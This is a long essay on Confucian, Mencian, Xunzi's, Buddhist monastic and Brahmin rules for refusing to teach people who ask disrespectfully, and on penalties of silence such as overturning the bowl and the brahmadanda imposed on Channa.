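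Mencius did not accept inability as an excuse for failing to be good, even when people made it on behalf of others. In 4A1, a minister who says that his lord is not capable of goodness is a thief. In 6B2, Mencius distinguishes people who cannot do something from people who do not do it. Anyone can walk slowly behind an elder brother, for example, so those who hurry ahead do not lack the ability. If Mencius gives up on someone, then, he should judge that person unwilling to change, never unable. This is narrower than Fritz's definition of hopelessness, which also covers people who cannot reason well enough to be convinced.

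Mencius thought a teacher should not take on his own son as a student. He explains in 4A18 that a teacher has to correct his pupil and gets angry when correction fails. The son then retorts that his father does not live up to his own teaching, and they hurt each other. Mencius says that in the past men taught one another's sons. This arrangement also lets a teacher give up on a pupil without breaking up a family.

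### People who ask in the wrong way

Teng Geng, the younger brother of the duke of Teng, came to study with Mencius, who never answered his questions. In 7A43 the disciple Gongduzi asks why, since Teng Geng had seemed to deserve courtesy. Mencius replies that he does not answer people who presume on any of five things when they ask:

- noble rank
- their own worth
- seniority
- past accomplishments
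- old acquaintance with him

Teng Geng was guilty of two kinds of presumption. Mencius does not say which, though rank is an easy guess. He also does not explain what is wrong with presumption, but a man who thinks his rank entitles him to an answer probably does not expect it to correct him.

Xunzi extended the rule to everyone in a conversation. In his first chapter, translated by D. C. Lau as *Encouragement to Learning* (2010), he tells the reader not to answer people who ask ill-mannered questions, question people who give ill-mannered answers, listen to ill-mannered explanations, or debate with anyone who is out to quarrel. A student may therefore give up on a rude teacher, which neither Confucius nor Mencius mentions in these passages.

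Xunzi also lets the teacher vary how much he teaches, whereas Mencius either answers or stays silent. The gentleman shows the general direction of the Way to someone with respectful manners, explains its principles to someone who speaks courteously, and gives the highest teaching to someone who seems docile. Like Confucius in Analects 15.8, Xunzi objects to silence as well as to wasted speech, and he calls it secretive to say nothing to someone who is ready to understand.

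According to Wang's *A Discussion of Xunzi's "Encouraging Learning" and Its Significance for Confucianism*, Xunzi sees learning as a lifelong process of moral self-cultivation that goes well beyond collecting knowledge. Manners matter so much to him because a rude question is evidence that this process has not begun. Xunzi also worried about bad company. He says that no gentleman will go near a fragrant root soaked in bilge water, and that a gentleman should choose his neighbourhood and companions just as carefully. A gentleman therefore has two reasons to avoid quarrelsome people, since they will not learn from him and may make him worse.

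The rule's weakness is that it keeps out the people who most need teaching. In the same chapter, Xunzi says that children of different peoples make the same sounds at birth and grow up with different customs because of teaching. By that reasoning, a rude young man may simply be untaught, and Xunzi puts the rites at the end of the course of study. Yet he doesn't require the teacher to give a warning or a second chance. Confucius handled the youth from Hu Village better in this respect, because he asked only that the young man come in a decent spirit that day.

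### When a refusal teaches

Mencius claims in 6B16 that declining to teach someone is a way of teaching them. He gives this only a sentence or two and does not explain how it works. The person he turns away would have to notice the refusal, work out the reason for it and care enough to change.

In *Analects* 17.20, Confucius refused to see Ru Bei, apparently a man of influence in Lu, and made sure he knew it. When Ru Bei came to ask for an audience, Confucius sent word that he was ill. As the messenger went out of the door, Confucius picked up his zither and sang so that Ru Bei would hear him. Pleading illness was polite, but on its own it would have hidden the refusal, and Ru Bei might have come back. Hearing the music, Ru Bei could tell that Confucius was well and did not want to see him.

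The song did not tell Ru Bei why Confucius had refused to see him. Eno links the episode to the saying just before it, in which Confucius wishes he could stop speaking and says that Heaven does not speak, yet the seasons turn. That explains Confucius's method, but the passage never says what Ru Bei had done wrong or whether he behaved differently afterwards. The song may have been a sharp reminder if he already knew his fault. Otherwise, he learned only that Confucius disliked him.

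Teng Geng was told even less. Gongduzi watched it happen and still had to ask what the silence meant, so Teng Geng probably didn't work it out himself. Something similar happens in 6B5. Chuzi, the chief minister of Qi, sent Mencius a gift of introduction, and Mencius accepted it without a reply. When Mencius later went to the capital, he did not call on Chuzi, although he had called on another man who had sent him a similar gift. A disciple thought he had caught Mencius being inconsistent. Mencius gave a cryptic explanation, from which the disciple understood that Chuzi could have visited Mencius in person, while the other man could not. The disciple then explained this to someone else, but apparently not to Chuzi.

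In both cases, only the disciples demonstrably learned something. Their learning may be reason enough to refuse someone publicly, but it is not the benefit Mencius claimed. In *Analects* 17.21, Confucius gives up arguing with his disciple Zai Wo, who wants to shorten the three years of mourning for a parent, and tells him to go ahead if he would feel comfortable. Confucius tells the others that Zai Wo lacks humanity and has forgotten how long his parents carried him only after Zai Wo has left, so Zai Wo could easily have gone away thinking he had won.

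People can also misread a departure. According to Mencius in 6B6, Confucius left Lu after his share of the sacrificial meat did not arrive. People who did not understand him thought he left over the meat itself, while those who did knew he left over a breach of ritual. Mencius seems content with this misunderstanding, and remarks that most people cannot understand why a gentleman acts as he does. If he is right, most people will not learn much from a gentleman's silence either.

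Refusals seem to teach best when the teacher also gives some spoken guidance. Eno suggests that Mencius 6B16 may refer to Cao Jiao, the brother of a ruler elsewhere, who asked Mencius whether anyone could become a sage. Mencius said yes, by acting like one. Cao Jiao then proposed to get a house from the local ruler and stay as a student. Mencius turned him down but told him to go home and learn there, saying that the Way was as easy to find as a broad road and that he would have more than enough teachers.

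In one story, a much harsher refusal worked. The minister Yi Yin said he would not associate with a stubborn man, and banished his own king, Taijia. Taijia reformed, and Yi Yin brought him back. The king was much more likely to notice exile than silence. When a disciple asks in 7A31 whether other ministers may do the same, Mencius says they may only if they have Yi Yin's integrity, because otherwise it is usurpation.

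A person whom a teacher refuses may understand the message and still not care. Mencius says in 7A7 that people who get by on clever tricks have no use for shame. Silence is therefore likely to work best on people who are already fairly decent and worst on the man in 4B28.

### Calling someone a brute

The obvious objection to 4B28 is that it lets a gentleman despise people with a clear conscience. He judges the other man to be an animal while the man is insulting him, and then no longer has to listen to him. Under Mencius's own ethics, the man might also lose his claim to humane treatment, because in 7A45 a gentleman cherishes creatures but reserves humanity for people. The judgement also looks very much like the objective attitude that Bhardwaj criticises, since nobody reproaches an animal for what it does.

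Mencius has a reply, though not in 4B28. He holds in 6A6 that everyone has the beginnings of goodness, including compassion and shame, and that people who turn out badly were not born defective. His example in 6A8 is Ox Mountain, which was once covered in trees. People from the nearby city cut them down, and cattle ate the new shoots, until visitors assumed that nothing had ever grown there. In the same way, Mencius says, people see a man who has become like a beast and assume that he never had the capacity for goodness. So "beast" describes what has happened to the man, not his nature. Most people are at some risk of this, since Mencius says in 4B19 that the difference between humans and animals is slight and that ordinary people throw it away.

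Xunzi, who disagreed with Mencius about human nature, similarly wrote that a person who abandons learning is a beast. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both philosophers argued that everyone has the capacity to become good.

Ox Mountain answers the charge of contempt, at least in theory, because a gentleman who remembers it can stop arguing with a man without thinking him worthless. But the same doctrine makes it harder to justify leaving him alone. Mencius says that anything grows with proper nourishment and withers without it. In 6A9 he complains that he rarely sees the king, and compares the king to a plant that gets one day of sun and then ten days of frost. If good company nourishes people in this way, a gentleman who withdraws leaves the brute to worse influences. Mencius never says who should look after such a man after the gentleman gives up on him.

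Mencius does make it easy for students to return. He says in 7B30 that he does not chase students who leave or turn away those who come, as long as they come in the right frame of mind. In 7B26 he applies this to people returning from rival schools, saying that Confucians should simply accept them. He complains that some of his colleagues keep arguing with them, like farmers who tie an escaped pig's legs after getting it back into its pen.

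## Buddhist rules against teaching disrespectful listeners

Xunzi told his readers not to answer ill-mannered questions but left them to decide what counted as ill-mannered. The monastic code of Theravada Buddhism, the main school in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, is far more specific. It forbids a monk to teach a healthy person who is wearing shoes, holding a sunshade or sitting on a higher seat than the monk's.

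The core of the code is the Patimokkha, a list of 227 rules that monks recite every fortnight. The rules run from grave offences to slight ones, as von Hinuber (1995) explains in *Buddhist Law According to the Theravada-Vinaya*. A monk who breaks one of the first four, on sex, theft, murder and false claims to supernatural powers, permanently loses his place in the order. The 75 sekhiya rules, near the end, cover training and etiquette, and are mostly about dress, bearing and table manners. Von Hinuber suspects that the order added them later. In an early discourse, a monk complains that he cannot keep "more than 150" rules, a figure that only makes sense without the sekhiya rules, since the other rules number 152.

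By tradition, the Buddha laid down every rule himself, and only after somebody had misbehaved. Each rule therefore comes with a story about the first offence, followed by the wording of the rule, definitions of its terms and a list of exemptions. According to *Structure of suttavibhanga*, a guide to this material, the compilers invented a story or used a template when nobody remembered the events, and they often made "the group of six monks" the culprits.

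*The training rule on holding a sunshade* (theravadan.pages.dev) describes the origin of sekhiya 57. The group of six monks taught people who were holding sunshades, and other monks complained. The Buddha told the six that such behaviour would affect people's confidence, and he forbade it. Some monks were then so afraid of doing wrong that they refused to teach sick people who were holding sunshades. The public complained, and the Buddha limited the rule to listeners who are not sick. All sixteen rules on teaching, numbers 57 to 72, have the same exemption.

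A monk who breaks one of these rules out of disrespect commits a *dukkata*, an offence of wrong conduct, for every line he teaches, or for every syllable if he teaches by the syllable. The offence is among the lightest in the code, and Tan (2008), in *Vera,haccāni Sutta*, says a monk deals with it by confessing to another monastic.

Teaching a disrespectful listener is an offence only if the monk himself is showing disrespect. He commits no offence if he doesn't notice that the listener is wearing sandals, or if he is sick, insane or in danger. Ignorance of the rule is no excuse, however. According to the ancient commentary, a new monk who makes no effort to learn the rules is showing disrespect. The listener commits no offence, because the code binds only monastics.

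### Sunshades, sandals and seats

Under the sixteen rules, a monk may not teach someone who is not ill and who is:

- holding a sunshade, a staff, a knife or another weapon (57 to 60)
- wearing shoes or sandals, whether of leather or not (61 and 62)
- in a vehicle, lying down, or sitting with the knees clasped (63 to 65)
- wearing a hat or turban, or covering the head with a robe or scarf (66 and 67)
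- on a seat while the monk sits on the ground, or on a higher seat than the monk's (68 and 69)
- sitting while the monk stands, walking ahead of him, or walking on a path while he walks beside it (70 to 72)

In *Sekhiya*, a chapter of his handbook on the code, the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu reports how earlier authorities limited these rules. A staff means a pole two metres long, perhaps because people fought with poles of that length, so a walking stick doesn't count. A monk may teach someone whose knife is in its sheath or whose gun is in its holster. A hat matters only if it hides all the hair, so the listener can push it back a little. A monk may also teach someone in a vehicle if he is sitting in it too, or a companion who walks beside him.

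The rules are very easy to apply, even easier than the count of three protests in the *Qu Li*, because the monk only has to look at the listener, without judging anyone's character or prospects. The listener can usually correct the problem in a few seconds. The rules also cover only the Dhamma, the Buddha's teaching. A monk may apparently still discuss other subjects with a man who is holding a bow, so the rules require him to refuse to teach but not to end the conversation.

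### The thief in the mango tree

The story behind Sekhiya 69, on high seats, is much fuller, and dhamma.gift's *Bhikkhu Vibhaṅga* prints it in translation. After rebuking the group of six, the Buddha tells them about a low-caste man in Benares whose pregnant wife craved mangoes out of season and said she would die without them. The king had a mango tree that was always in fruit, so the man climbed it and hid.

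The king then came to the same tree with his brahmin counsellor. The king sat on a high seat and learned the Vedas, the brahmins' sacred texts, while the brahmin taught him from a low one. The thief thought they were both wrong-headed to learn and teach like this. He thought he was no better himself, since he was stealing mangoes because of a woman, and then he fell out of the tree.

The thief told the two men that neither of them understood what was good. The brahmin replied that he had eaten the finest rice with meat curry, and that this was why he did not practise the teaching that noble people praise. The thief cursed wealth and popularity that come from wrong conduct, and urged the brahmin to give up his position and take up a religious life, since other people would do the cooking. The Buddha adds that this way of teaching displeased him even then, apparently in an earlier life, so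 it must displease him now.

The brahmin is at fault for letting the meals he receives determine how he teaches. Mencius declined a salary in Qi because he worried about the same kind of compromise. Monks faced this temptation too, since they depended on lay people for food and had good reason to please a generous host. This helps explain why the code penalises the teacher rather than the listener.

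### Udayi and the brahmin lady

A monk named Udayi had a disrespectful host in the discourse *Verahaccāni* (SN 35.133, translated by Bodhi, 2000). He was staying in a mango grove when a young brahmin visited him and was delighted by his talk. The young man praised Udayi to his teacher, a brahmin lady of the Verahaccani clan, who told him to invite Udayi to a meal the next day.

She served the food herself. When Udayi had finished eating, she put on her sandals, sat down on a high seat, covered her head and said, "Preach the Dhamma, ascetic." Udayi called her "sister", answered that there would be an occasion for that, and got up and left.

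Tan matches her conduct to sekhiya 61, 67 and 69, and notes that she also left out a polite form of address. Udayi didn't rebuke her or tell her what was wrong, and his answer put the lesson off without ruling it out. When the young man came back from a second visit full of praise, she complained that Udayi had walked out when she asked him to teach. The young man explained that Udayi had left because she wore sandals, sat on a high seat and covered her head, and monks like Udayi revere the Dhamma. She told him to invite Udayi again.

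Udayi accepted. After this meal she took off her sandals, sat on a low seat and uncovered her head. She called him "Venerable sir" and asked a question instead of ordering a sermon. She wanted to know what the arahants, people who have reached full awakening, say must exist for there to be pleasure and pain, and what must cease for there to be none. Udayi answered that pleasure and pain exist when the eye exists and don't when it doesn't, and that the same holds for the other senses and the mind. She asked him to regard her as a lay follower for the rest of her life.

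Udayi behaved better than the brahmin under the mango tree, because he ate a good meal and still refused to teach in return. The story is also a better example than any in Mencius of a refusal that taught somebody something. But the lady learned the reason for Udayi's refusal from her student, and without him she would probably have gone on thinking that the monk was rude. Udayi may have expected the student to explain, though this is not in the discourse.

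Tan thinks she was probably just unfamiliar with the etiquette. He also dates the discourse to after the Buddha's death, partly because it alludes to the sekhiya rules. If he is right, someone may have composed the story to illustrate the rules, which would make its happy ending weak evidence that refusals like Udayi's usually work.

### What the rules protect

The young man explained that monks revere the Dhamma, so on his account the rules protect the teaching. Thanissaro agrees in *Sekhiya*, tracing the rules to a discourse in which the Buddha, who had no teacher of his own to honour, honoured the Dhamma he had discovered. Another chapter of the handbook, *Respect*, supports this view with a rule that ties the high seat to the teaching, whoever gives it. Senior monks are normally entitled to the best seats, but a junior monk who is explaining the Dhamma may sit as high as they do, or higher.

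The rules may also help the listener learn. In the same chapter, Thanissaro calls respect a condition for gaining knowledge, because it creates an atmosphere in which people can learn. Tan argues that the brahmin lady was still in a "worldly" frame of mind at the first meal, and that the rules prepare a listener socially and mentally for the teaching. This is plausible, because a proud person may find it hard to take off their sandals and move to a lower seat, and someone who has done so has in effect admitted to having something to learn.

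The details of the rules fit this second purpose less well. According to the commentary, a monk may teach a man whose servant holds a sunshade over him, though that man is surely no readier to learn than one who holds his own. A monk lying down may teach people who are standing, but a standing monk may not teach people who are sitting, even though seated listeners would probably find it easier to concentrate.

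The Buddha's own complaint in the origin stories was about public confidence. Access to Insight's *The Buddhist Monk's Discipline* lists traditional reasons for having monastic rules, including pleasing people not yet pleased with the Dhamma and establishing the true Dhamma. If onlookers expected a teacher to sit above his pupils, a monk who taught from the floor might make the Dhamma seem of little value. But people also complained when the monks turned away the sick, so strictness could damage confidence too.

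### Good fields and poor ones

The Buddha was much less selective about people's beliefs. In SN 42.7 (*Desanaa Sutta*, translated by Walshe), a village headman named Asibandhakaputta asks whether the Buddha has compassion for all living beings. The Buddha says he does, and the headman asks why he then teaches some people more fully than others.

The Buddha asks the headman to imagine a farmer with three fields, one excellent, one middling, and one poor, with sandy, salty soil. The headman says the farmer would sow the excellent field first and the middling one next. He might or might not sow the poor one, which could at least yield cattle food. The Buddha compares the excellent field to his monks and nuns, the middling one to his lay followers, and the poor one to the wanderers and brahmins of other sects. He teaches this last group too, because understanding even a single phrase would do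 them good for a long time. dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, which translates this as "even a single sentence", follows the fields with a similar comparison about three waterpots. Tan points out in *Khetta Desana* that the headman himself belonged to the third group, so the Buddha was teaching one of its members as he spoke.

The Buddha seems not to have shared Seneca's worry that advice could lose its force through overuse. He teaches people in order of priority, as the farmer sows his fields, but he always teaches the last group, whereas the farmer may leave his last field unsown.

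A monk can follow both the sekhiya rules and the example of the three fields, because the fields represent how committed people are to the Buddha, while the rules concern what a listener is doing at that moment. The brahmin lady counted as a poor field at both meals, and Udayi taught her once she had changed her seat. He would not have taught even a devoted lay follower who stayed on a high seat.

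The rules still conflict somewhat with the idea that a single sentence can do lasting good, since every refusal risks losing that good. Udayi could have given the lady one sentence before he left. The risk is small if the listener soon corrects the problem, but she can only do so if she knows what it is. None of the sixteen rules appears to forbid a monk from asking someone to put down a sunshade, and by the reasoning of SN 42.7 he probably should ask. Buddhist communities do penalize persistent offenders among their own members by no longer speaking to them, but a visitor's keeping her sandals on hardly warrants a penalty.

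Brahmin jurists used the same farming image but came to the opposite conclusion. Verses 2.110 to 2.115 of the *Manusmriti*, a Sanskrit law code from around the beginning of the common era, deal with unfit students. Under verse 110, a wise man should not explain anything unasked or answer someone who asks improperly, but should act like a simpleton even though he knows the answer. According to verse 111 in the siva.sh translation, improper teaching or asking leads to death or enmity. A teacher should not sow sacred knowledge where he can expect no merit, wealth or obedience, just as nobody sows good seed on barren land. Even in terrible hardship, he should die with his knowledge rather than sow it there. Learning, personified as a woman, then begs a brahmin not to hand her over to a scorner, but to give her to a brahmin who is pure, chaste and attentive.

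The idea also appears outside this code. The notes in Jha's *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi* quote a very similar rule from another law text, the *Baudhayana Dharmasutra*. They also quote a digest that takes the rule to mean that teaching a heretic who neglects his duties brings no merit. The Buddha's third field consists largely of people he might have called heretics. Unlike the thief in the mango tree, the *Manusmriti* also accepts wealth as a reason to teach.

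### Rank, and customs that have changed

A critic could fairly object that the sekhiya rules also enforce status and have little to do with whether a listener is receptive. *Sekhiya* explains that a sunshade was a sign of rank at the time, and a high seat presumably was too. Thanissaro suspects that the commentary let monks teach a man under someone else's sunshade as a concession to royalty. If the rules were meant to make proud people receptive, kings should have been the last to get a concession. Other parts of the code rank people openly. *Respect* lists every woman and everyone outside the order among the people to whom a monk may not bow.

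The objection is partly right, since the rules do put the monk above the listener. But they mostly require people of high rank to set aside the signs of that rank during a lesson, and refusing to do so may well indicate how they would take correction. Mencius seems to have thought so when he refused to answer Teng Geng. In the mango story, a low-caste thief sees what is wrong, and one of the people he condemns is a king.

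The rules are hardest to defend when the listener intends no disrespect, as with the sick people with sunshades and, if Tan is right, the brahmin lady. The code exempted the sick only after the public complained, and it has no exemption for people who don't know the custom.

Many of the old signs of disrespect no longer carry that meaning, but monks cannot simply drop the rules based on them. Von Hinuber finds that the order never removed a rule from the Patimokkha, and kept one about building monasteries long after its exact meaning had become obscure. Monks can still interpret the rules. Thanissaro notes that people no longer always regard footwear as disrespectful, and suggests in *Sekhiya* that monks might extend the exemption for illness to any listener who would find the ancient etiquette inconvenient or awkward.

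That definition of illness is generous, but it has precedents. A monk in a village normally may not cover his head or use a sunshade unless he is ill. Thanissaro counts unbearable heat or cold as illness under the rule on head covering, and the commentary counts mental discomfort as illness under the rule on sunshades. Thanissaro is more direct in *Protocols*, a chapter on related customs, where he writes that a monk who departs from them because times and cultures have changed is not being disrespectful and incurs no penalty. The sixteen rules on teaching are not among those customs, but the penalty for breaking them also depends on disrespect.

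The same approach can make the rules stricter. Thanissaro notes that people now have many ways of showing disrespect that the rules do not mention. By analogy, he says, one could argue that a monk should not teach anyone who shows disrespect in any way. For example, a man who films a talk to mock it may be sitting barefoot on the floor, as a respectful listener would. Refusing to teach him would serve the purpose of the rules better than refusing to teach someone for wearing shoes, but the monk would have to judge the man's intentions, which the original rules do not require.

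*Discipline and Conventions*, a guide for lay people by the Bodhinyanarama monastery in New Zealand, describes the practice in Western branches of the Thai Forest Tradition, where monks and nuns teach only when invited. The guide advises hosts to prepare a room where people can listen respectfully and to give the speaker a suitable seat. For an informal discussion, this may just mean arranging the chairs so that everyone can talk. The finer points of etiquette are optional, according to the guide, and visitors should adopt them only when they feel ready. It also advises hosts to consult the speaker about the arrangements, so that a monk can mention any problem with the seating before lunch.

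## How Buddhist communities stop speaking to an offender

Udayi put off one lesson when he walked out on the brahmin lady, and she was free to invite him again. The monastic code contains heavier measures, which cut a person off from a teacher or a whole community. A preceptor can dismiss his pupil, and a community can refuse a lay person's alms or suspend one of its own monks. The Buddha ordered monks not to speak at all to an offender named Channa, a penalty called the *brahmadanda*.

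### Sending a pupil away

A new monk lives with a preceptor, waits on him and learns from him. The *Mahavagga* (I.27), part of the monastic code, lets the preceptor dismiss a pupil who behaves badly. In Khematto's translation, he may say "I dismiss you", "Don't come back here" or "Take away your robes and bowl", or tell the pupil to stop waiting on him. A gesture is enough, but the dismissal doesn't count unless he communicates it somehow. A preceptor therefore can't simply become distant and leave the pupil to guess, as Mencius did with Teng Geng.

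A preceptor needs no vote and no set number of warnings to dismiss a pupil, so a bad-tempered one could easily abuse this power. When dismissed pupils did not apologise, the Buddha made it an offence not to. Preceptors then refused to forgive those who did, even after the Buddha told them to forgive. The pupils, in the older translation on Wikipitaka, "went away, or returned to the world, or went over to other schools". After that, the Buddha made it an offence to withhold forgiveness from a pupil who asks for it. The text on tipitaka.theravada.su has the same sequence for other teachers and their pupils.

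Mencius took students back if they came in the right frame of mind. The Buddhist preceptor has less discretion, because the rule gives him no time to judge whether a pupil's apology is sincere. A pupil could presumably apologise, misbehave and apologise again. The Buddha seems to have thought this was less of a danger than losing pupils for good.

Some preceptors also dismissed pupils who behaved well and kept pupils who behaved badly. Monks reported both faults to the Buddha, who forbade dismissing a well-behaved pupil. The complaint about keeping badly behaved pupils suggests that a preceptor could be too patient as well as too harsh.

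### Overturning the bowl

The monastic code does not bind lay people, but they earn religious merit by feeding monks, so a community can penalise a lay offender by refusing their food. Monks call this overturning the bowl, and they lose meals by it too.

dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* translates the story of the first case, from the *Cullavagga* (V.20), the companion volume to the *Mahavagga*. Vaddha, a man of the Licchavi clan, greeted two monks who were his friends, Mettiya and Bhumajaka. They did not reply. He greeted them twice more and then asked what he had done wrong. They said that a monk named Dabba had treated them badly and that Vaddha was taking no interest. If he liked, he could get Dabba expelled by telling the Buddha that Dabba had raped his wife. Vaddha agreed, and repeated the accusation just as they had worded it.

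The Buddha assembled the monks and questioned Dabba, who at first answered only that the Buddha knew what he was like. When the Buddha pressed him for a straight answer, Dabba said he had never had sex, even in a dream. The Buddha told the community to overturn its bowl to Vaddha. To do this, one monk puts the motion to the meeting, and the others approve it by keeping silent.

The next morning the Buddha's attendant Ananda told Vaddha the news, and Vaddha fainted. He then went to the Buddha with his family and friends, in wet clothes and with wet hair, and confessed that he had been foolish. The Buddha forgave him and told the monks to turn the bowl upright. Vaddha had to ask the community three times for this.

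The same chapter lists eight grounds for the penalty, which also appear in a short discourse, AN 8.87. A community may overturn its bowl to a lay person who:

- tries to stop monks from receiving gifts
- tries to harm monks
- tries to make them lose their lodgings
- abuses and reviles them
- causes divisions among them
- disparages the Buddha
- disparages his teaching
- disparages the monastic community

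Thanissaro covers the procedure in *Disciplinary Transactions*, another chapter of his handbook. According to the ancient commentary, any one of the eight grounds is enough to overturn the bowl, and the community should tell other communities to refuse the household's gifts too. The lay person need not be at the meeting. In the story, the Buddha questions Dabba three times, but there is no mention of him questioning Vaddha. To have the bowl turned upright, the offender must stop the conduct, avoid everything else listed in the eight grounds, and make a formal request.

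The last three grounds are worrying, because a lay person who disparages the community may be right. Public complaints prompted many of the rules in the code, including the exemption that lets monks teach sick people holding sunshades. A community that punished its critics too readily would have lost a useful check on its behaviour.

Vaddha's case is also a reason to be careful about using silence to pressure someone. He lied after his two friends refused to answer him, and confessed when the community stopped accepting food from him. The community was far more honest, since it told him the reason and left him a way back. But he gave in both times, and a man so anxious to keep the monks' company might well have confessed to something he had not done.

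Nolot (1999) points out in *Studies in Vinaya Technical Terms IV-X* that a monk who offends a lay person faces a matching procedure. *Disciplinary Transactions* translates the original case, in which a monk named Sudhamma lived in a monastery that belonged to a householder named Citta. Citta always consulted Sudhamma before inviting other monks to a meal. When he invited some eminent elders without asking first, Sudhamma refused to join them. Sudhamma came to inspect the food anyway, and remarked that only one thing was missing, a sesame sweet whose name was apparently an insult. Citta compared him to the offspring of a hen and a crow, which could neither crow nor caw properly. Sudhamma said that Citta was insulting him and that he was leaving the monastery. Citta asked him to stay and offered to go on supporting him, but Sudhamma left to complain to the Buddha, who sent him back to apologise.

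Sudhamma walked out and was also at fault, a possibility that Mencius's gentleman checks for first. The procedure also allows for a householder who will not forgive. Another monk goes with the offender and asks on his behalf, finally in the name of the whole community. If that fails, the offender confesses to his companion where the householder can see and hear him. The community may then lift the penalty, so an unforgiving householder cannot keep it in force forever.

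### Suspending a monk who will not be corrected

A community may suspend a monk who admits doing something but refuses to see it as an offence, refuses to make amends for an offence, or will not give up a pernicious view of the teaching. It first has to charge him, question him about the events and get him to acknowledge what he did, all at a meeting he attends. The monks can start with milder penalties, such as censure, which takes away privileges like training new monks.

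A suspended monk is still a monk and must keep up his training, but he may not take part in the community's formal business or stay under the same roof as a monk in good standing. A monk in good standing who shares teaching or goods with him commits an offence, so his friends cannot soften the penalty. If he keeps to the restrictions, he can ask the community to lift the suspension.

Thanissaro argues that these measures are meant as instruction, not retribution. He relies on MN 65, a discourse in which the Buddha explains why monks press some offenders and spare others. They take their time over a monk who evades questions and gets angry, and settle matters quickly with one who cooperates, even if he has committed more offences. They also go easy on a monk who has only a little faith and affection left, so that he does not lose what remains, just as relatives protect a one-eyed man's remaining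 eye.

As Thanissaro accepts, this means that two monks with the same offence may get different penalties. It also means that the penalty has no effect on anyone who does not value his standing in the community. The procedure does not cover a monk who lies about what he did. The others can put pressure on him, but if he keeps lying, they can only leave him alone and hope that his conscience will trouble him some day. An honest dissenter, who admits what he did but denies that it was wrong, is therefore easier to suspend than a liar.

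Communities also suspended people for bad reasons. A monk named Kassapagotta looked after some visiting monks and stopped once they had settled in. They accused him of an offence, and when he could not see what it was, they suspended him for not seeing it. The Buddha ruled that he had done nothing wrong and that the suspension was not valid. Nolot notes that suspending a monk on groundless charges is itself an offence.

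### Channa gets the silence he asked for

Channa had been the Buddha's charioteer and gone with him when he left home to seek awakening. He thought this put him beyond correction. In the account on dhamma.gift, monks at Kosambi told him that something he was doing was not allowed, and he replied that he should be correcting them: "The Buddha is mine; the Teaching is mine." He said the rest of them were like grass, sticks and leaves that a strong wind had swept together.

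The Buddha responded with a rule about monks who refuse correction. The monk it describes tells the others not to say anything to him, good or bad, and promises to say nothing to them. They must ask him to accept correction and to correct them in return, since the community has grown through mutual correction. They ask up to three times in private and three times before the community, which then makes a formal appeal with three announcements. If he still refuses at the end, he commits one of the *sanghadisesa* offences, the second most serious class in the code. *Saṅghādisesa* describes the penalty as a period of penance and probation.

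Any monk who hears of such behaviour and says nothing commits a minor offence, so the monks were not allowed to give up on Channa without speaking up, however difficult he was.

Channa also prompted a lesser rule, against disrespect, by again doing things that monks had just told him were not allowed. At some point the community suspended him for refusing to acknowledge an offence. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Channa*, from a later commentary, he verbally abuses the Buddha's two chief disciples, Sariputta and Moggallana. He complains that he has been with the Buddha since the night the Buddha left home, and that these two now go about calling themselves the chief disciples. The Buddha sends for him three times. Channa listens in silence, then leaves and starts abusing them again.

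The Buddha then told the monks that they would not be able to teach Channa while the Buddha was alive, but would succeed after the Buddha's death. The story includes no explanation, but presumably Channa could ignore the other monks as long as he could boast of his tie to their teacher.

In the discourse DN 16, shortly before his death, the Buddha orders the *brahmadanda* for the monk Channa. Channa may say whatever he likes, but the other monks must not speak to him, instruct him or admonish him. The monk in the rule asks for nearly the same treatment when he tells the others to leave him alone.

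After the Buddha's death, Ananda told Channa of the penalty. Thanissaro compares two early accounts of what followed. In the *Cullavagga*, Channa fainted, then practised alone and soon reached full awakening. When he asked Ananda to lift the penalty, Ananda told him that it had ended at the moment he awakened. In SN 22.90, Channa sought instruction from other monks and awakened on hearing a discourse from Ananda. In the later commentary, he begged Ananda not to ruin him and afterwards did his duties faithfully.

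The two early accounts differ on whether silence was enough to reform Channa. In one, the shock of it led him to reform on his own. In the other, it only made him willing to listen, and he went to Ananda for teaching, so somebody had to start talking to him again. The second account is easier to believe, but it doesn't explain how monks could teach a man they had been ordered not to teach.

DN 16 gives no conditions for ending the penalty either. Thanissaro points out that none of these passages treats it as a procedure that communities may use, and concludes that only the Buddha could impose it. A monk who improved a good deal without reaching full awakening would have had no obvious way to end it.

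*To Kesin the Horsetrainer* helps explain Channa's collapse. After Kesin admits to killing untamable horses, the Buddha shocks him by saying that he kills untamable people too. He explains that he and their observant companions stop speaking to them. He calls this being "totally destroyed" in his teaching and discipline, and Kesin agrees.

A monk joins the order to learn from people further along the path. If they stop correcting him, he loses most of what he came for, so the community's silence can hardly seem neutral to him. But since Channa reformed, he cannot have been untamable in Kesin's sense, and the silence was one more method of training him, though a harsh one.

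### The Buddha walks out on his own monks

The Buddha once withdrew from the whole community at Kosambi. dhamma.gift's *Khandhaka and Mahāvagga 10* traces the quarrel there to a suspension. A learned and conscientious monk thought he had committed an offence, and the other monks disagreed. Later both sides changed their minds, and the others suspended him for refusing to recognise the offence. He told his friends that the suspension was invalid and gathered a following.

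The Buddha went to both parties. In *The Kosambī Khandhaka*, another translation of the chapter, he warns the monks who imposed the suspension not to suspend a man because they think "It's clear to us" when this may split the community. He tells the other party that a monk who understands how serious a split is should confess, even if only because he trusts his colleagues' judgement. Neither side took this advice. They held separate ceremonies, argued in the dining halls and began grabbing one another.

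When the Buddha told the quarrelling monks to stop, one monk asked him to go and enjoy his meditation and leave the quarrel to them. He appealed again and got the same reply. He then told them about Dighavu, a prince whose parents had been killed by a king. When the king later fell asleep on his lap, Dighavu drew his sword but spared him. After the monks rebuffed a third appeal, the Buddha concluded that these foolish men would not be easy to persuade, and left. He came back once, recited some verses to the assembled monks about hatred and why it is better to walk alone than with fools, and went away.

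The Buddha visited three monks who lived together in harmony, and then stayed by himself in a forest, where an elephant that was tired of its herd fetched water for him. He reflected that he was now at ease, as he had not been among the quarrelling monks. He noticed this relief afterwards and did not leave to get it. Relief for the person who leaves is not among the usual grounds for withdrawal. A later chronicle, Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The 10th Rains Retreat (Pāḷileyyaka)*, calls his lone departure a device to admonish the monks. The *Mahavagga* mentions no such plan, and his last thought before leaving suggests that he saw no use in a fourth appeal.

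The Buddha's absence affected the lay people first. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Book I. Pairs, Yamaka Vagga*, they came to the monastery to see him and learned why he had left. According to the *Mahavagga*, they decided to stop bowing to the monks and giving them alms, so that the monks would leave, give up the robe or make peace with the Buddha. The monks soon set out for Savatthi, where the Buddha was staying, to settle the dispute.

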